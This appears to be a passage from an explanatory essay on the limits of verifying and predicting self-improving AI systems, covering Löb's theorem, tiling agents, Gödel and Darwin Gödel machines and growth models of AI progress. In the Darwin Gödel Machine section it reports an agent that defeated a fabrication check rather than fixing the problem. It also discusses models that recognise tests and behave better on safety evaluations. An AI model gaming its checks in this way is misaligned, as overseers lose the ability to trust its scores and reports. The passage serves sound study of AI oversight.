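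Cleverer methods don't need to try every input, but they have limits too. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied very small networks, with no more than four neurons in any layer, whose output becomes their next input. The question is whether such a network, starting somewhere in one region of values, ever reaches another region. Bournez and colleagues proved that its difficulty depends on the time limit:

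| Limit on the number of repetitions | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Small enough to write as one tally mark per repetition | NP-complete: people can check a proposed solution quickly, but know no quick way to find one |
| Written in ordinary digits, so 30 digits can allow about 10^30 repetitions | NEXP-complete: provably beyond any efficient method |
| None | Undecidable |

Keeping the network narrow therefore doesn't make it easy to check, although a short time limit helps. These are worst-case results, and a well-designed system may be much easier to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can guarantee an AI system's good behaviour in open-ended use, but Großmann accepts that restricted systems need not be hard to verify.

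Developers ensure that a language model's responses end by stopping each one after a fixed length. Melo and colleagues warn that this guarantee disappears once the model runs in a loop as an agent, since the loop may never end. They propose limiting the whole agent and building it only from parts with proven properties. They also suggest a filter, in which a judging program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The filter works if the judging program is right, and they acknowledge that writing that program is the main difficulty. It is nearly the only difficulty when the program has to answer a question such as "will this plan hurt anyone?"

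A checker can also be allowed to return "unknown". It can then be correct every time it returns "yes" or "no", and engineers can refuse to run anything it doesn't approve. Compilers for many programming languages work this way. They reject any program in which they can't rule out certain errors, including some that would have run correctly.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that, because of this caution, an accurate checker cannot certify some programs that people who trust its accuracy can tell are safe. One such program runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. An accurate checker cannot approve this program, so the program behaves well. The paper also proves a version with probabilities, in which a well-calibrated checker must abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

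Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can settle for approximate answers with a small error rate. They point out that people open phone apps every day, though nobody has proved that doing so won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence carries over to superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because confidence in apps comes from long experience with similar programs, and people have no such experience with superintelligent ones.

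### Programs that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. It represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Some rules preserve a safety property in some programs and destroy it in others. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no general procedure can determine whether a program will keep the property after the next modification. The proof treats keeping the property after that modification as itself a property that Rice's theorem covers.

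He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, though he adds that this doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe. His conclusion is too strong. Suppose version 1 of a program prints the first digit of pi and stops, version 2 prints the second digit and stops, and so on. What the program does keeps changing, yet one short proof shows that every version prints a single digit and stops.

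Engineers could, in principle, design a self-improvement loop in which no version may install a successor without a proof that the successor is safe. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even when finding it was hard. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, complicates this plan if the successor reasons the same way as its predecessor. Today, the engineers would also have to reject nearly every improvement a model proposed, because the successor's habits come from a training run and nobody can state "does no harm" as a mathematical property.

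### Processes with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s, and at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many processes allow no such shortcut. He called them computationally irreducible. A predictor has to go through about as many steps as the process itself to learn its result.

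His favourite example is rule 30. It starts with a row of white cells containing one black cell, and produces each new row from the row above:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Here black counts as true, and "left", "centre" and "right" are the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if either the left cell is black or at least one of the other two is, but not both. The rule is simple, but the column beneath the starting cell looks random, and there is no known way to calculate its millionth cell without doing most of the work of producing the pattern. This doesn't prove that no shortcut exists, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling a precise version of the question.

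Irreducibility limits how few steps a prediction can take, but a faster computer can still get ahead of the process by running a copy. Weather forecasters do something similar when they simulate tomorrow's weather in an hour. Speed is less helpful for predicting AI development, because the companies that train the largest models already use some of the most powerful computers in the world. If a training run occupies all of a company's chips for three weeks, nobody else is likely to produce the same model in three days and report its behaviour in advance.

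A process with no shortcut to its details can still have predictable averages. For example, about half the cells computed so far in rule 30's central column are black. Similarly, a gauge can measure the pressure in a tyre even though nobody can follow every molecule of air inside. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) looked for simpler rules that describe the large-scale behaviour of patterns like Wolfram's. They succeeded for most of the rules they examined, including one that can run any computer program, but not for rule 30.

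AI developers rely on this difference between details and averages. They can often estimate a large model's average error from much smaller training runs, but they can't tell from that estimate whether the model will be wordy. Averages are most dependable when an outcome has many small causes and no dominant one. The average effect of a thousand minor improvements to a training procedure may be fairly steady, but one major discovery could outweigh them all.

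### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that discoveries make history itself unpredictable. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that history follows laws that allow people to forecast its course. The core of his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
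2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second premise with an imagined conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe a wheel, and in describing it he invents it.

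The first premise is even more plausible for a self-improvement loop than for history in general, since each discovery about AI goes directly into building the next system. The second also seems right about the content of discoveries, because engineers who could write down the training method that will produce model C would use it to produce model B. But when AI systems do the research, they may already know things that people will learn only later, as AlphaZero knew things about chess before grandmasters did. People might learn of a discovery earlier by questioning the system, but this wouldn't help with discoveries that no system has made yet.

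The conclusion goes further than the premises allow, because people can foresee much about a discovery without knowing all of it. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and predicted the properties of the missing elements. Gallium, discovered in 1875, fitted one of the gaps. Brady knew the answer to the five-state Busy Beaver problem more than 30 years before anyone could prove it. Anyone could also follow the collaboration's progress by counting the machines it had left to settle, without knowing which method would come next. The completed proof still came as a surprise in spring 2024.

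The timing of a single discovery can be almost impossible to predict. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to complete it. Presumably nobody was better placed to judge how close he was. But the rate of progress over many discoveries can be much steadier. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, even though engineers at the start could not have described the manufacturing methods used at the end. A self-improvement loop might break such a trend by changing the number of researchers and how fast they work. Physical limits would still apply, whatever the researchers discovered.

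Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore supports the moderate reading. It rules out a detailed forecast of what a self-improvement loop will discover, and of any part of the outcome that depends on those details, but it doesn't rule out forecasts of the loop's pace.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

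People's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay gave this problem a precise form in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that the brain is deterministic and a scientist correctly calculates that a woman is about to choose tea. If he tells her, he changes the state of her brain, so his calculation no longer applies. He may be able to find a prediction that would come true if she believed it, but because its truth depends on her belief, she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay accepted that the scientist could still predict her choice correctly if he didn't tell her.

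The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping a prediction secret might not be enough. Someone who wants to be unpredictable, and who has the same information and computing power as the predictor, can work out the prediction for herself and then do something else, as `contrary` does. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument gives each side as much time as it needs to finish its calculation, and that both sides cannot have this at once. The side that can compute more succeeds, so prediction remains possible in principle, but this is little help to people trying to predict an uncooperative AI system that can outcompute them.

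Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument without assuming that the system wants to be unpredictable:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. If people had a procedure for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system would act safely, the system could apply the procedure to itself and so predict the result of its deliberation.
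3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

The second premise assumes that the procedure must be simpler than the system. But the argument's main weakness is that predicting whether a decision will be safe is different from predicting the decision itself. A person choosing between pasta and ratatouille can be certain in advance that she won't eat something inedible, but she still has to choose. Similarly, we can be certain that model A won't open files it cannot open, without knowing what it will decide to do.

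Economists found that a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own effects. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed this in 1954. Suppose that investors provide more money when they expect model C soon, so that a published forecast of p months causes C to arrive after

6 + p/2 months.

A forecast of 20 months would be wrong, because C would arrive after 16, but a forecast of 12 months would be right, because 6 + 12/2 = 12. A correct forecast always exists if the possible answers lie within fixed limits and a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the result.

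People don't always react so smoothly. Suppose instead that C will arrive in nine months if nobody interferes, but a regulator will delay it to 24 months if the published forecast is under 12. Any forecast under 12 months then delays C to 24, and any other forecast lets it arrive in nine, so no published number can be right. The forecaster can still say "nine months, unless the regulator steps in", which is true and is what the regulator needs to know.

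Machine-learning researchers now use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that affect what they predict. Großmann extends the idea to human values, suggesting that AI systems may gradually change the preferences by which people later judge them. A safety test forecasts how a model will behave after release, so it can have a similar problem. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts describing evaluation procedures and found that the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Developers can respond as MacKay's scientist would, by keeping their tests out of the training data, but this works only until a model can recognise tests on its own.

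## Trusting a successor system whose actions cannot be predicted

People have to approve a successor before it acts, but they can't predict what it will do if it is more capable than they are. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a rule for anyone who builds such a system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that whoever approves a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. The same rule applies when an AI system gives the approval.

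The approval then has to rest on general properties of the design that hold for all the successor's actions, such as having no access to certain files. Reasoning this way about an agent more intelligent than oneself is called Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares it to visiting a new city. A driver plans her route in advance but trusts her later self to manage the individual steps.

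General properties are harder to verify when a system has more freedom. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Programmers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The artificial general has to run an entire war and has far more opportunity to devise strategies that nobody expected.

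### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with one part that acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and another that searches for proofs. Its programmers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and whatever they know about the environment. They add a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's success over its remaining life and subtracts the cost of its computing time. The machine then repeats these steps:

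1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite and tries to prove that making it now would yield higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
2. If the proof succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.
3. If the proof fails, the search continues.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite. A proof that rewriting now is better than waiting must therefore account for every alternative the machine might find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

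Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites, either because Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a proof that they are useful or because the proof is too long for the machine to find. He thought this should not worry us, since humans cannot do much either about a rewrite that nobody can prove useful. This is not very convincing, because engineers often adopt unproven improvements by trying them out.

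A proof also covers only what the axioms and the utility function describe. If the utility function counted only test scores and training costs, a Gödel machine could correctly prove that it should replace model A with model B, even if B was wordy and overconfident.

### The Löbian obstacle

If a rewrite replaces the proof searcher, the machine must rely on proofs that its successor has not yet found. Soares and Fallenstein describe the argument one would like such a machine to make: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. A theorem that the German mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system cannot make this argument about itself.

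Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement in it. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".
2. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it does, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together with L, this gives P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
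3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and by step 3 it proves P.

Suppose T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it. T could then prove this for 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

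Suppose that system A reasons in a formal theory T and is considering a successor B, which also reasons in T and acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. A can read B's design and prove "if B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe". To approve B, A needs to prove "if B takes an action, then the action is safe". The missing step is "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe without B's help. A would therefore have to check B's possible actions one at a time, which Vinge's principle rules out when B is more capable than A. AI safety researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

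An engineer who believes that T is sound can see that B will act safely, although A cannot prove it in T. The engineer could also approve a chain of successors in advance, provided that every version kept T and the same rule for acting. No successor could then change its logic, but that restriction seems quite modest.

### Ways around the obstacle

A could reason in a stronger system that adds to T the axiom that everything T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in the stronger system. If each parent has to be one level stronger than its successor, a system that starts 100 levels above T can approve only 100 generations. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its parent, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

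An agent that simply assumes its later self will behave well faces what *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, and is satisfied once it believes it will press the button later. It can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which can do the same, so the button is never pressed.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors as strong as themselves. They called these tiling agents because the same design repeats across generations, like tiles on a floor. One of their constructions uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next. To avoid a contradiction, the system at level n trusts the next only if the number n does not encode a proof that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. The system can check any particular number, but it cannot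 prove the condition for all numbers. This lets trust extend through any number of successors. However, the system also proves that some number fails the condition, which would mean that set theory is contradictory, and hardly any mathematician believes that.

Another construction adds an unknown number k. The parent may rely on a successor's proof if k is above zero, but must replace k with k − 1 in the conclusion. Mathematicians can prove from outside the agent's formal system that k can be arbitrarily large, which is enough for a chain of successors of any chosen length. Nobody has explained what k would mean to the agent. These constructions show that a system can approve an equally strong successor without contradicting itself, but few engineers would want to build an agent with such beliefs.

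Agents that deal in probabilities may not need such tricks. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts to assign probabilities to logical statements. But Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on his observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. They sketched a proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility will not prefer to modify itself, even if it doesn't know what it will do later.

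The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot force further modifications. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it comes close to violating Vinge's principle. They expect even the most realistic theorems to keep some limits on self-modification, because some consequences of a permanent change are always still to come, so no agent can learn from experience how good the change is.

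A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that lack the time to work out everything that follows from what they know. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. A person may know every part of the machine and still be unsure which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing its path takes too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, since it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows the result.

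In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities in such cases. A logical inductor gives odds on mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and no bettor with limited computing power can exploit those odds for unlimited profit at limited risk. Demski and colleagues start from logical inductors partly because they can reason sensibly about themselves. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and when Demski and Martín Soto tried to base a decision procedure on logical induction, the result was "not a very good one" and led to no tiling theorem. Demski and his co-authors write that such theorems still have "a long way to go" before they can yield significant practical advice.

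Even a perfect tiling theorem would establish only that agents pass a property on to their successors, whether it is good or bad. If model A had learned to value long answers for their own sake, its successors would value them too under a design that tiled.

### Testing instead of proving

Engineers can test a successor without axioms or a formal definition of safety, as long as they can recognise a bad result. However, testing gives them direct evidence only about the cases they try. A system that fails one task in 1,000 has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of completing 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. The tasks it faces after release may also differ from those in the test.

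A case from 2002 shows how a design can pass a test for the wrong reason. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that evolved electronic circuits to produce an oscillator, which generates a repeating signal. As Soares and Fallenstein recount, the resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It produced the right output in the laboratory, but presumably only while the computers were there. A proof about the circuit would not have revealed this either, unless somebody had thought to include radio waves in the axioms. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is not enough, and people also need to understand why a system should work outside the test. Their argument is sound, but nobody understands today's large models in that way, so developers rely mainly on tests.

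### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, because they thought most changes could not, in practice, be proven to help. For example, an extra tool may confuse an AI system rather than help it, depending on the underlying model's training.

Their system produces coding agents, which are programs that allow a language model to read, write and run code. The language model itself never changes. An agent rewrites only the code around it, such as its tools and the order in which it does things. This rewriting is itself a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with better scores on coding tests would also be better at improving itself. Each round has four steps:

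1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

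Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Agents improved in understandable ways, such as learning to replace specific pieces of text instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The gains also carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the best agent's.

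Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts of its design removed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change held back everything that followed. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that approved only immediate improvements would have rejected them and ended the lineage that produced it.

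Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in these agents. But in a separate experiment on fabricated output, one agent improved its score by defeating the check for fabrication instead of fixing the problem. They warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, the loop could make the resulting faults worse with each generation.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several later systems of this kind that loosen some of the restrictions. The developers of one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own test score was only weakly related to how much its descendants improved. They therefore judged each agent by the results of its whole line of descent, and obtained better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine in less than half the computing time. This matters for anyone who approves successors on the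 basis of tests, because an accurate score for model B may be a poor guide to models C and D.

Live-SWE-Agent (2025) modifies its own tools while it works on a task, which leaves little opportunity to test a change before the agent uses it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) can edit even the procedure by which they modify themselves. As successors become able to change more of a system, an engineer can assume less about what will be true of all of them. At the very least, they must not be able to change the program that scores them, or the scores become meaningless.

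### Small losses over many generations

Tests can show that a successor probably has a property, but a small chance of error in each generation can add up. Suppose that model A admits when it doesn't know an answer, and that each generation passes this habit on to the next with probability p. The chance that all of the next n generations have the habit is

p^n

If p is 0.99, the chance for 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If p is 0.999, it is about 0.90. A hundred generations is a lot for models that take months to train. But the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, though many were siblings rather than successive generations.

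The calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the others, and the result can be very different if failures have a common cause. Suppose the training method has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that destroys the habit immediately, and that without the flaw the habit is never lost. The habit then has a 0.99 chance of surviving 100 generations. The risk could also grow as the models become harder to understand. If p is 0.999 for the first 50 generations and 0.98 for the next 50, the chance of survival is about 0.35, slightly lower than if p were 0.99 throughout.

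The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects anything between generations. If people catch nine out of ten losses before approving a successor and go back to the previous version each time, the risk per generation falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of survival rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. They may also repair a loss later. The table shows the chance that the hundredth successor has the habit, whether or not some earlier generation lost it:

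| Chance of passing the habit on | Chance of repairing a loss in each later generation | Chance that the hundredth successor has the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | None | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

With repair, the chance no longer falls towards zero. In the last row it settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or about 0.98. Over many generations, moderately good repair therefore preserves the habit better than a tenfold reduction in the risk of loss. There is still a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 generations loses the habit, so repair helps only if a faulty model does no irreversible damage before people repair it.

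People must also notice a loss before they can repair it. A model that has stopped admitting ignorance may be just as misleading when its developers ask about its own faults. Suppose people never detect one loss in ten and repair the others at the rate in the last row. The chance that the habit is present is then about 0.89 after 100 generations and 0.37 after 1,000.

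## How fast AI-driven progress would go, and why estimates diverge

The faster one AI system follows another, the less time people have to notice and repair a fault. Published estimates of that pace differ enormously. Most use the same equation, so much of the disagreement is about the values of a few numbers in it and about what it leaves out.

### The growth model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a formula that economists use to describe innovation:

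growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is software capability, E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time A doubles.

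Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, then E is proportional to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

Better software now speeds up research by adding AI researchers, but each improvement also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, which slows research down. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, show which effect is stronger. Roughly, r is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls without reaching zero if r is below 1.

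Small differences in r matter a great deal. With β set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes three months, the first ten go as follows:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 61 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 8 hours | 6.5 months |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. A regulator would have five years to respond at r = 0.8 but barely half a year at r = 1.9. Even in the slowest row, progress is very rapid compared with almost any other technology, so evidence that r is below 1 would not be evidence that the loop is harmless.

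### Why the curve reaches infinity

When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the example, capability becomes infinite after about 23 months at r = 1.2. At r = 1.9, it becomes infinite about nine hours after the tenth doubling.

Some growth models predict that AI progress will become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. Physicists who get an infinite answer usually conclude that their equation has left something out, and Ord recommends treating growth models the same way.

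Growth models can omit an upper limit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) recalls a well-known model from 1960 that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 curve fit the recent past quite well, but no one could have used it to predict when it would stop working. Ord points out that a growth curve for AI could also be accurate over a very large range of capabilities before it eventually fails.

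The equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. It assumes that each improvement immediately contributes to the next, but in practice people or AI systems must first build, train and deploy the successor. Ord compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound takes that long to travel back.

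If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to have a finite sum. For example, if the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two months. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

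A minimum generation time still allows growth that most people would call an explosion. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current value. Capability then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five generations, which takes 15 months if each generation takes three months.

The generation time also shows roughly when the equation becomes unreliable. At r = 1.9 in the table, the fourth doubling takes two weeks. If each trial run occupies the company's chips for three weeks, as it did for model A, the forecast becomes doubtful after five and a half months, when capability has risen only eightfold. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can currently take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this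 way.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 analysed the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data are compatible with a loop that slows down. Chan and colleagues, who number more than 20 and include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence preliminary. Their argument that progress could accelerate tenfold uses the central estimates and has four steps:

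1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
3. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
4. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months.

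At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows the loop.

The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Ord explains that growth theorists normally assume a λ of at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. AI research may work like this, but it seems more likely that something else was growing at the same time. If we keep β at 1.01 and reduce λ to 1, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears. If we reduce both exponents and keep their ratio r the same, tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The second correction is milder because it leaves r, which determines only whether growth accelerates, unchanged and reduces λ − β, which determines how sharply growth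 accelerates with each doubling.

Computing power is an obvious candidate for the missing factor. Companies hired more researchers and bought far more chips over the same years, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credited to research effort may have come from the chips. Some software improvements also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues accept that this probably biases r upwards for a loop on fixed hardware.

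Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. The formula also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to more researchers, but a brilliant scientist may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which could bias their result in either direction.

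It isn't even clear what A should measure. If software halves the cost of running an AI system, a company can run twice as many AI researchers for the same money, which fits the formula. But if software makes training more efficient, the company gets a more capable system, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency for A. Ord objects that models in which A stands for efficiency describe a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. Such models predict how much research AI systems could do, and only indirectly what a successor could do.

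### Forethought's models

A year earlier, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a similar argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They considered AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system, and concluded that the feedback from such systems could overcome diminishing returns. They also considered systems that speed up their own training, which would shorten the generation time, although they didn't expect it to keep falling indefinitely.

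Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large the acceleration might be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model has three main unknowns: the immediate jump in pace when AI systems take over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They thought the loop was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about 20% likely to compress more than ten years into less than one.

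The immediate jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate around 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it may be too cautious in this respect. But a workforce a thousand times larger is unlikely to make progress a thousand times faster, particularly if the researchers have to share the same chips.

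Eth and Davidson also helped write the 2026 paper, so its agreement with Forethought's work is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Chips, data and the remaining human work

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Suppose that research effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers and on the chips available for experiments:

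E = √(AI researchers × chips for experiments)

With the chips fixed, doubling A now raises E by only about 41%. This halves r, for example from 1.4 to 0.7, and the loop slows down. But if a clever researcher can learn as much from a few small experiments as an ordinary one learns from many large ones, the chips matter less and r stays closer to its original value.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to test whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In one version of their analysis, researchers largely could. When Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, researchers could hardly make up for the shortage at all. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but others may appear only at full scale.

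Tasks that AI systems cannot do impose a different limit. If such tasks take up 10% of the working time on a project, and AI systems do the other 90% instantly, the project goes ten times as fast. It can go no faster unless AI systems learn to do some of the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which automation produces an explosion despite such tasks if it advances fast enough in both hardware and software. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much time those tasks take.

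Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now generate their own practice material and learn from whether their answers are correct. Much AI research provides this kind of feedback too, because a test can show whether a change made training cheaper. Biology provides much less, since experiments have to wait for cells to grow. A loop might therefore accelerate AI research considerably while the models it produces improve much more slowly at medicine.

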